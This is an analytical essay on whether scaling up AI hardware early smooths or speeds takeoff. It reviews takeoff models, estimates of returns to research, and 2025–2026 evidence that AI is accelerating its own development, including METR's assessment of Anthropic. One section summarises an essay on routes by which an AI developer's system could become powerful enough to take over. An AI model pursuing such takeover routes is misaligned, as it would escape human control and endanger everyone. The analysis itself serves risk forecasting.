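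The 9% figure comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points more. When the older model was released, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks, while engineers in a later Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

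The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the return. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, each would have added just over 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

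The threshold is uncertain for the same reason r is. If software efficiency has really been improving tenfold a year and research effort has still only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which would put the 9% estimate above it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that research has not yet passed the point of self-sustaining acceleration, and we can infer little from it about what will happen when AI can do far more of the work.

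### How fast progress would accelerate

If r is above 1, progress could accelerate slowly or very quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, fully automated research would progress ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After eight or nine doublings, progress is ten times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months.

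The calculation depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years, because r determines whether progress accelerates and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

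The calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace. A lab that replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers would probably start much faster. If automation itself made research four times as fast, a further tenfold acceleration would take about four months with the original values.

All these figures assume that r stays constant while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. But r has to fall eventually, because research can't improve software beyond its physical limits. Forethought sees no particular reason why those limits would be just above the first AI systems that can automate research, but nobody knows where they are. The equation is also untested at such speeds.

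### What the objection needs

The objection to early scaling requires only a large burst of software progress, not an explosion. A burst can happen if r is near or above 1, or if automation gives research a large one-time boost.

Forethought shows that a boost could produce large software gains even if r is only 0.7. Each doubling of software then takes 35% longer than the one before. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought considers one to two months a reasonable ballpark for the first doubling. When it published its report in 2025, software efficiency was doubling about every six months.

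The table applies the same rule to other cases and shows how many times more efficient software becomes in the first year. The figures assume that no work is duplicated and that hardware stays fixed. A dash means the equation diverges before the year ends.

| First doubling takes | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.4 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 2 months | 14 | 64 | – |
| 1 month | 46 | 4,100 | – |

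Without a boost, r hardly matters in the first year, because software improves by a factor of three to five in every case. With a large boost, even an r of 0.7 produces a burst of progress that safety work and regulation probably could not keep up with. We cannot tell from existing data whether r is above or below 1, but the objection still holds in many of the cases where it is below 1.

A boost could also fade sooner than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a chip, and less with new model designs. Suppose two processes each use half of a lab's computation and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation that process needs, the lab's overall efficiency would at most double. Code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can also only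 double in speed. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the part AI can't improve makes up most of the total.

Early scaling may affect r. Forethought points out that if returns decline as software approaches its limits, r is more likely to be above 1 when AI automates research early.

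## What do takeoff models say when more or less hardware is left to add?

In models that follow a whole takeoff, spare hardware matters most before AI can do all the research. If AI that can do all mental work needs only modestly more computation than AI that can do a fifth of it, idle chips can shorten the time between the two from years to months. Once AI can do all the research, spare hardware matters mainly where software progress would otherwise stall. Only the oldest of these models deals with spare hardware directly. For the others, the effect has to be inferred from how they treat chips.

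### Distance and speed

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) calculates how long a takeoff would last by dividing distance by speed, as one would for a drive. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

In Davidson's model, takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work and ends when it could readily do all of it. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt to the AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to replace the people who do the work now. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so 20% is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach a 5% threshold through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world.

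The distance is how much more effective compute a developer needs to train the second kind of AI than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. The evidence is thin:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would be enough, which gives a gap of about 100,000.
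- People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests. If that relationship held far outside the human range, a brain ten times as large would cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training computation.
- Companies find it hard to hand over part of a job to a machine. AI might therefore do little of the world's work until it is nearly able to do all of it, which would make the gap smaller.

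The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson splits the hardware part of it in two:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expected all three to grow faster once governments and investors "wake up" to what AI is worth.

Spending can rise if the world makes more chips or if the largest training run uses a bigger share of existing chips. Davidson thought the chip supply could double about every three years, based on the chip industry's growth, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War. He guessed that the largest run's share could triple every year until it reached a ceiling.

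**Better chips** come from research, and each doubling of cumulative research spending has given about five doublings of computation per dollar. But a sudden rise in annual budgets takes years to raise the cumulative total much, so Davidson expected computation per dollar to keep doubling about every three years at first.

Research also improves software. Davidson assumed 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending, and a doubling about every 2.2 years.

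Of all these, only the share of existing chips is an overhang. The rest depends on factories or discoveries that don't exist yet.

In 2022, the hardware overhang was large enough that a developer could have scaled up the largest published training run by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 without any new factories. That run used about 3 × 10^24 operations. According to one estimate in the report, the world's separate graphics chips could together perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year. Davidson thought a single training run could realistically use a tenth of the world's computing capacity, for example 30% of the chips for four months. The scale-up factor also allows for other kinds of chips.

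Davidson expected the remaining factor to fall to only 10 to 100 by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the supply of suitable chips would grow only fivefold. If that is right, ordinary competition uses up most of the overhang within a few years, whether or not anyone is trying to make takeoff smoother.

### What idle chips do to the speed

The report briefly discusses early scaling. Davidson imagines a company that buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips, and trains a model on 100 times as much computation as anyone has used before. If the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is a factor of 100 or less, AI could cross it in one leap. Davidson calls scaling up before AI reaches 20% a "sure-fire way to avoid this scenario", because nobody could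 then scale up that much at once. But Davidson didn't recommend it, because large training runs might draw the attention of investors and governments and bring AGI forward by many years.

The simplest version of the framework leaves out any help from AI and is easy to rerun with other amounts of spare hardware. Chip production, chip design and software together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. Using a growing share of the world's chips doubles that to about fivefold a year until no spare chips are left. The table shows how many years AI would need to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. In the last column, a developer puts all the spare chips to use within a year, which Davidson considered conceivable but unlikely.

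| Gap in effective compute | No spare chips | Room for 10 times more | Room for 100 times more | Room for 100 times more, used within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5 |

If the gap is 100, using idle chips can shorten takeoff from five years to ten months. If the gap is 10,000, it can halve a ten-year takeoff, but the remaining half still depends on new chips and better software. The effect also depends heavily on how fast a developer can put idle chips to use. If the gap is 100 and the developer's share of chips only triples each year, it crosses the gap before it can use more than about a tenfold reserve.

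These figures probably overstate the effect of hardware. Davidson deliberately chose a slow rate of software progress, and Tadepalli's later average is about 2.5-fold a year for software alone. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap without spare chips would take six years instead of ten, and a hundredfold reserve could save at most three years instead of five.

Davidson's main results come from a larger simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, in which AI speeds up research on both chips and software as it learns to do more tasks. With his best-guess settings, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI doesn't speed up this research and about five if it does. A rule of thumb in Open Philanthropy's summary reproduces most of the difference. Under this rule, the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, as research capacity is in Tadepalli's model when σ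 is near 0.

The same rule can be applied to idle chips. If a developer has enough of them to cross half of the 10,000-fold gap at once, a factor of 100, and this takes AI from 20% of tasks to 60%, the rest of the takeoff lasts about 1.2 years. Without idle chips, the developer needs about 3.6 years to get from 20% to 60%, and the rest still takes 1.2 years.

Early scaling is valuable in this example because it preserves three and a half years in which people can watch AI that is already useful but still limited. It does not lengthen the last 1.2 years, when AI is doing most of the work and progress is fastest. Supporters of early scaling can fairly point out that regulators and safety researchers would be learning what to do during the early years. Critics can answer that the most dangerous systems arrive in the last 1.2 years.

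Davidson ran the full model 10,000 times with randomly chosen settings. The median takeoff took 2.9 years, a tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. He traced the takeoffs of less than a year mostly to two causes. Early scaling would remove the first, a small gap combined with plenty of spare chips. It wouldn't help with the second, which is that AI may already do much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive work.

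### Short timelines for two different reasons

In Davidson's model, takeoff is usually faster when AGI arrives early. When he lowered the typical training requirement for AGI by a factor of about 100,000, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. If AGI is easy to build, the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers have more chips left to add. Altman's argument assumed instead that AGI would leave a smaller overhang if it came soon.

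This doesn't refute Altman, because AGI can come early for different reasons. The overhang will be large if AGI comes early because it was easier than expected, but small if it comes early because labs rushed to use every chip they could find. Labs can choose only whether to rush, so the argument for early scaling is about the second case. But a forecaster who knows only that AGI looks close can't tell how much hardware is idle.

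According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms advanced faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating his model gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. For a takeoff that begins before 2030, Davidson expected developers to have room for another 10- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power. Labs have been using up that room quickly since he wrote, so the upper end now looks too high.

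### Where Davidson's clock stops

Davidson counts takeoff as ending when AI can do all cognitive work. The objection to early scaling is mostly about what happens after that, and his report covers that period in much less detail. He thought AI would probably go on to far exceed human ability in less than a year. He expected the first doubling of software efficiency to take a month or less, and he gave about a 65% chance that software would then improve faster and faster for a time on a roughly fixed stock of chips. He acknowledged that experiments that need a lot of computing power, or training runs that take months, might prevent this.

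Davidson therefore held in the same report that scaling up early removes one cause of a sudden takeoff on the way to full automation, and that a software burst probably follows anyway.

Hardware also improves in his model. In the median simulation, computation per dollar doubles every 2.7 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.3 years when it is one year away, because AI is by then doing much of the chip research. The model includes a delay between designing a chip and making it, but it ignores delays in putting AI to work, so the 0.3-year doubling time is probably too short. If it is even roughly right, chips not yet designed could matter more in the final year before full automation than chips sitting idle today.

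The model also leaves out training data and investors' reasons for spending what they do. It assumes that AI improves continuously with effort. Davidson put the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, somewhere around human ability, at about 6%, and he raised his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year to account for it. No amount of early scaling would do much to smooth a jump caused by a new algorithm.

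### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) uses the same basic method. As the AI Futures Project describes it, GATE divides software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes a gap in effective compute between automating 20% of them and automating all. The amount of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the chips available to run AI workers, and the chips available for experiments. With median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

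In GATE, a developer with more spare hardware could train a larger model, run more AI workers and test more ideas. This would probably lead to an earlier AGI and a shorter takeoff, as in Davidson's model, although this is an inference from GATE's structure and not one of its published results. GATE also estimates how much computation AGI needs by comparing AI with the human brain, which is the weakest part of Davidson's method.

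The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, took a different approach, estimating the computation needed by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It did this in a model released in December 2025 to replace the one behind the scenario. The new model's median date for full automation of coding is about 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. Most of the change comes from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

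For the overhang, what happens after that date is more important. The model follows a single leading project through three stages:

1. AI replaces the project's whole coding staff.
2. AI comes to match the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
3. AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, which the group defines by comparison with people. The gap between this AI and the best human experts must be twice the gap between those experts and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

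In these models, hardware mainly limits experiments. Once AI writes all the code, writing it faster helps less and less because the project lacks the chips to run more experiments. Better research taste makes up for the shortage by making each experiment more informative. In the fastest simulations, taste improves so quickly that each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. The outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

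In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the project gets more computing power.

Idle chips would probably only make fast takeoffs somewhat faster, but they could be decisive where progress would otherwise stall. A stalled project could buy the spare chips and continue, but if it had already used them all, it would have to wait for factories to make more. In these cases, using up spare chips early would turn some sudden takeoffs into slow ones, though the AI Futures Project hasn't published a test of this.

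In simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, 26% go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. The other 57% take longer or never get there. Some of those are slow for other reasons, but there is room for hardware to make a difference.

The model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Lifland thinks these effects might matter within a year, despite their longer delays. He also expects labs with a huge AI workforce to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Mainly for these reasons, he puts the chance of takeoff in under a year at 30% and in under three years at 60%, both higher than the model's estimates. The three-year figure differs from the model's by much more, as we would expect if new hardware mostly helps takeoffs that software can't complete by itself. Early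 scaling would also do less to smooth takeoff if AI helps make the chips that a stalled project needs.

### When AI improves the chips as well

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account than Davidson's earlier work. In its model, progress in one field of research raises the productivity of others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

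In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all of the software research and only 5% of the research in other fields. As with the equation for fixed hardware, the infinity is a sign that a limit missing from the model would stop growth first. Bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do don't change the result, provided AI takes over those tasks fast enough.

It may seem strange that 5% could matter. A simple calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how it can. Suppose AI does all the software research and a share *s* of the chip research, while the number of chips and the number of human chip researchers stay constant. Better software gives the lab more AI researchers, some of them work on chips, and the better chips run still more AI researchers. If AI and human work are moderately good substitutes (σ = 1), progress accelerates when

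r for software + *s* × r for chips > 1

If r for software is 0.8, software progress alone would slow down. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimated r for chips at 5.2, based on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. With *s* at 5%, the sum is 0.8 + (0.05 × 5.2) = 1.06, so progress accelerates.

The calculation leaves out the years it takes to turn a new design into a working data centre. The return to chip research may also be lower by the time AI does it, since chips will be closer to their physical limits. Still, returns have been so much higher for chip research than for software research that even a small contribution from AI can change the result.

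The starting stock of chips doesn't appear in this condition either, so more idle chips would make the explosion happen sooner but wouldn't affect whether it happens. The same is probably true of the 2026 model, because its condition for explosive growth depends on how strong the feedback loops are. This is again an inference, since the six-year result comes from a single simple simulation that didn't compare different starting stocks.

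Forethought had earlier estimated the odds for each loop separately, giving roughly a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the one that depends on building factories. If software falls short and chip production takes over, AI progress would accelerate over years instead of months. Early scaling would be most useful in that case, because a developer with idle chips could otherwise jump ahead in the meantime. If the software loop works by itself, the other two are too slow to matter much in the first few months, so early scaling's effects on them wouldn't matter much then either.

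### A second push from the chip factories

The best reply on behalf of early scaling comes from an essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen about how AI could become powerful enough to take over. Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a leading developer could build such an AI before AI has massively increased chip production, by which they mean more than tenfold above the existing trend. Most discussions assume that this would require software to improve itself in an accelerating loop. Greenblatt and Mallen argue that it wouldn't, because a developer could get there in other ways:

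- Ordinary progress in algorithms and scale might happen to be very fast at the critical point.
- The developer might buy up much more of the world's existing chip production, using its revenue or an impressive demonstration to raise the money.
- Somebody might find a major new method with many easy improvements to follow, as seems to have happened with reasoning models in 2024.
- Automation might give software a single large boost that later fades.
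- Competitors might be so far behind that the developer can afford to go slowly.

Existing chip production that AI companies could buy is a hardware overhang in a broader sense than a stock of unused chips, because factories that make phone processors today could make AI chips instead. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI accounted for about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so switching all of it to AI would have raised the supply of AI chips almost sevenfold. TSMC's revenue was only about $100 billion a year, so a successful AI company could hope to buy that production much sooner than it could afford a large number of new factories. AI has very likely taken a larger share of production since then, which would leave less to convert.

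Extra chips would multiply the gains from software. In the earlier example with r at 0.7 and a first doubling in two months, software becomes 14 times as efficient in a year. If the developer also gets seven times as many chips, its effective compute rises almost 100-fold, even before counting the additional research those chips make possible. A moderate software burst is therefore much more dangerous when a lot of hardware is left to add, which weakens the objection to early scaling, because that objection treats the software burst as the main danger.

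Greenblatt and Mallen put the chance that such a route is feasible at about 75%, assuming that AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, and the chance that it actually happens at about 60%. Greenblatt's estimate for a self-sustaining software loop was only about 50%, so he evidently gives the other routes considerable weight. Buying more chips is only one of several such routes, and the essay doesn't break that weight down by route.

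Having to build new factories would make takeoff safer in some ways, which gives supporters of early scaling an argument that Altman didn't make. A factory takes two to five years to build, according to estimates Davidson collected. A developer that needed many of them would have to sell AI widely or put it to work in the chip industry, so the world would see how powerful the AI had become. The developer would also depend on companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government could insist on a say. If AI already uses nearly all the advanced factories when it takes over research, any further big increase in hardware has to come slowly and publicly, through new factories.

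As with any early scaling, the drawback is a faster start. If λ is 0.6, a developer that already owns seven times as many chips does automated research about three times as fast from the first day.

One reader of the essay doubted that algorithmic progress would ever far outpace hardware growth. AI has advanced by scaling up chips, algorithms and spending together, the reader argued, and chip production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, so the historical trend already includes that difference. This is a reasonable doubt about the software loop, but it barely applies to buying existing chip production, which relies on the same combination of inputs as past progress.

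An opposing reply is that additional chips might be only a weak second push, because AI with much better research taste might hardly need new experiments. The best human researchers seem to learn perhaps ten times as much from each experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains and training are nearly the same. If such small differences matter so much, AI that differs from people far more might have much better taste still. The argument makes it plausible that taste can rise well above the human level, but the tenfold figure is a guess, and some of the difference between researchers is surely luck. The assumption about taste also separates the fast simulations from the stalled ones in the AI Futures Model.

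The table compares what each model implies for the overhang.

| Model | Effect of more spare hardware at the start | What early scaling leaves in place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) | Shorter takeoff before full automation, from years to months if the gap is small | The final stretch before full automation, and a probable software burst after it | Davidson's own discussion, plus a rerun of his simplest version |
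| GATE (2025) | Earlier AGI and probably a shorter takeoff | Faster research as AI takes over more tasks | Inference; no published test |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Little change where better research taste is enough; a restart where progress would fizzle | Takeoffs driven by research taste | Inference; no published test |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | An earlier explosion, with the same condition for having one | Feedback between software, chips and the economy | Inference; no published test |
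| Greenblatt and Mallen | A second push that doesn't need a software loop | Software loops, one-time boosts and new methods | Argument without a simulation |

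## Has progress stayed smooth as AI took over research work in 2025 and 2026?

Progress stayed mostly smooth in 2025 and 2026, but it also sped up. Only one model from those two years looks like a jump, and that case is debatable. The period is a partial test of the argument for early scaling. Developers were using new chips about as fast as they could get them while AI took over a growing share of their research, but people still directed the research and the supply of chips kept growing.

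### More chips, and more work for AI

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Since hardware growth wasn't speeding up, any acceleration in AI progress over the same period probably had another cause, unless the leading labs were taking a larger share of the chips.

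Automation grew much faster. Anthropic estimated that AI did 1% of its research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that staff gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 23% of these unaided in March and 46% in October. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models.

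OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of Tadepalli's automation condition. The share of these tasks that agents could not finish fell from 77% to 54% in seven months. That is a rate of about 46% a year, well above the 28% the condition requires. But the condition counts only gains from software. If software accounts for a little under half of the improvement, as Tadepalli estimates for time horizons, the share would fall by about 24% a year on fixed chips, close to the threshold. The comparison is crude because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may have chosen differently in October.

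The AI systems newly doing this research work also need hardware. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

### Faster progress, with one possible jump

Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably strong reasons to expect a leap in 2025. Labs were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and METR's time horizon for the best models might have reached eight hours by August, but it did not. The horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps, although several serious training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's. Supporters of early scaling can fairly count this as evidence for their view, because labs put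 a lot of new hardware to use and abilities rose fairly steadily.

Progress had begun to accelerate before AI did much research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Human researchers developed the method these models use, which is to work through a problem at length before answering.

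The one possible jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table gives METR's time horizons for some models from that winter and spring, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column shows the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, which is a stricter standard.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
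| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

At 50% reliability, Mythos looks like a continuation of the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. At 80%, it looks much more like a jump, because the horizon became 2.7 times as long in two months, which would have taken about six months at the 2025 pace. METR's 95% interval for the 17.4-hour estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is too wide to show which description is better. OpenAI's models showed no progress on this measure between December and March.

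If Mythos was a jump, hardware may have caused it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic also trained it on five times the computation, hardware alone would have added about 10 points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this would be about nine months' progress at once. Early scaling is supposed to prevent such jumps, and this one would have happened because a developer still had room to scale up unusually far. Todd also notes that one model is weak evidence of a new trend, and that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up.

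Later releases brought smaller gains. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, which was above the earlier trend but only five points higher than the previous best. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

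They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate of about 29 points a year implies an earlier rate of about 15, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for the whole industry.

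The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

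The acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned it may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Choosing what to study is a messy task, and it may be one of the last parts of AI research that people hand over to AI.

It matters whether the data show a steeper slope or a single step, because one larger model could produce a step without AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as a step at Mythos with the old slope on either side, but that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are added. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agrees that a step alone is not enough, but finds that a step at Mythos followed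 by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. This is one pseudonymous commenter's fit to a handful of points, so the 1.63 figure means little. Still, a hardware jump combined with a smaller acceleration is at least as plausible as a doubling of the slope with no step.

Outsiders can't check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. The published case is therefore weaker than the one METR's staff saw, and the staff disagreed about some of it.

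METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also suggests that Anthropic had been cautious about announcing an acceleration. The reviewers thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic's policy defines this as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met this threshold.

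### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Training compute was still growing and improving the models, but it had also been doing so before the acceleration.

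If software supplied all the extra speed, researchers must have become far more productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, shows why with a calculation that assumes hardware and software normally each contribute half of progress. If hardware's contribution stays the same, software has to advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, and experiments grow only at their usual rate, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software. The table applies this reasoning to several of METR's figures.

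| Overall pace compared with before | Software pace needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (with models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 (METR's best estimate) | 3 | 9 |
| 3 (high end) | 5 | 25 |

Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each of them had ten days to work for every day that passes. The estimate also allows for the easy ideas that Anthropic has used up by working faster.

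Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which fits well, but such reports deserve caution. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The amount of code merged is a more objective measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Given these numbers, a two- or threefold gain is easy to believe and a tenfold gain is possible.

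The automation figures also make tenfold look high. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, a lab that has automated 26% of its tasks can do only about twice as much research as its people could alone, however many AI systems it runs. For Cotra's estimate to be right, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with work it can't yet do by itself.

AI also struggled in a direct test on research that experts had already heavily optimised. METR asked six models to improve on a March 2026 entry in a contest where people compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress once METR had checked their results. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains large enough to compete with human labour on cost, and only up to a few thousand dollars of spending. Anthropic's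 internal models are newer and its researchers work alongside them, so the test doesn't refute a large gain at Anthropic, but it does suggest that gains are smaller where the easy improvements have already been made.

Despite these doubts, the year's evidence has narrowed the dispute over compute bottlenecks. In Davidson's model with equal weights for labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 means that unlimited labour can at most double the speed of software progress. METR's best estimate implies a larger gain than that, even if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, but the low end of its range does not. An elasticity of 0.71, which allows a sixfold gain, is consistent with every row of the table.

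Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Labour growth accelerated but compute growth did not, so if the scarcer input always set the pace of research, progress should hardly have changed. He thinks this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has heard from economists, but not bottlenecks that appear somewhat later, which he had always found more plausible.

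### What the two years can test

Using up hardware early evidently does not prevent acceleration. Progress sped up even though growth in chip sales slowed and the labs used what chips they could get. This is evidence against the view that AI would advance only as fast as factories could deliver chips.

But progress can accelerate without sudden jumps, and the evidence on jumps is more favorable to early scaling. With the possible exception of Mythos, each new model was a modest improvement on the last. The case for early scaling included the prediction that there would be few jumps while spare hardware was scarce. The objection to it rested on the prediction that software would speed up progress once AI did the research. Both predictions have held up reasonably well so far.

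No lab in the record held back hardware, so nobody can observe what would have happened if labs had left more of it unused. A developer with a larger reserve might have followed Opus 4.6 with a model 50 times as large instead of five times. But labs that scaled up more slowly would probably have built AI able to help with research later, so the acceleration of 2026 might not have started yet.

Hardware may also explain more of the acceleration than METR's finding about training compute suggests, because AI systems that do research run on chips too. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold, and most of that increase must have come from moving chips between jobs. A lab that has filled its data centres still has this reserve of chips it can move from other work.

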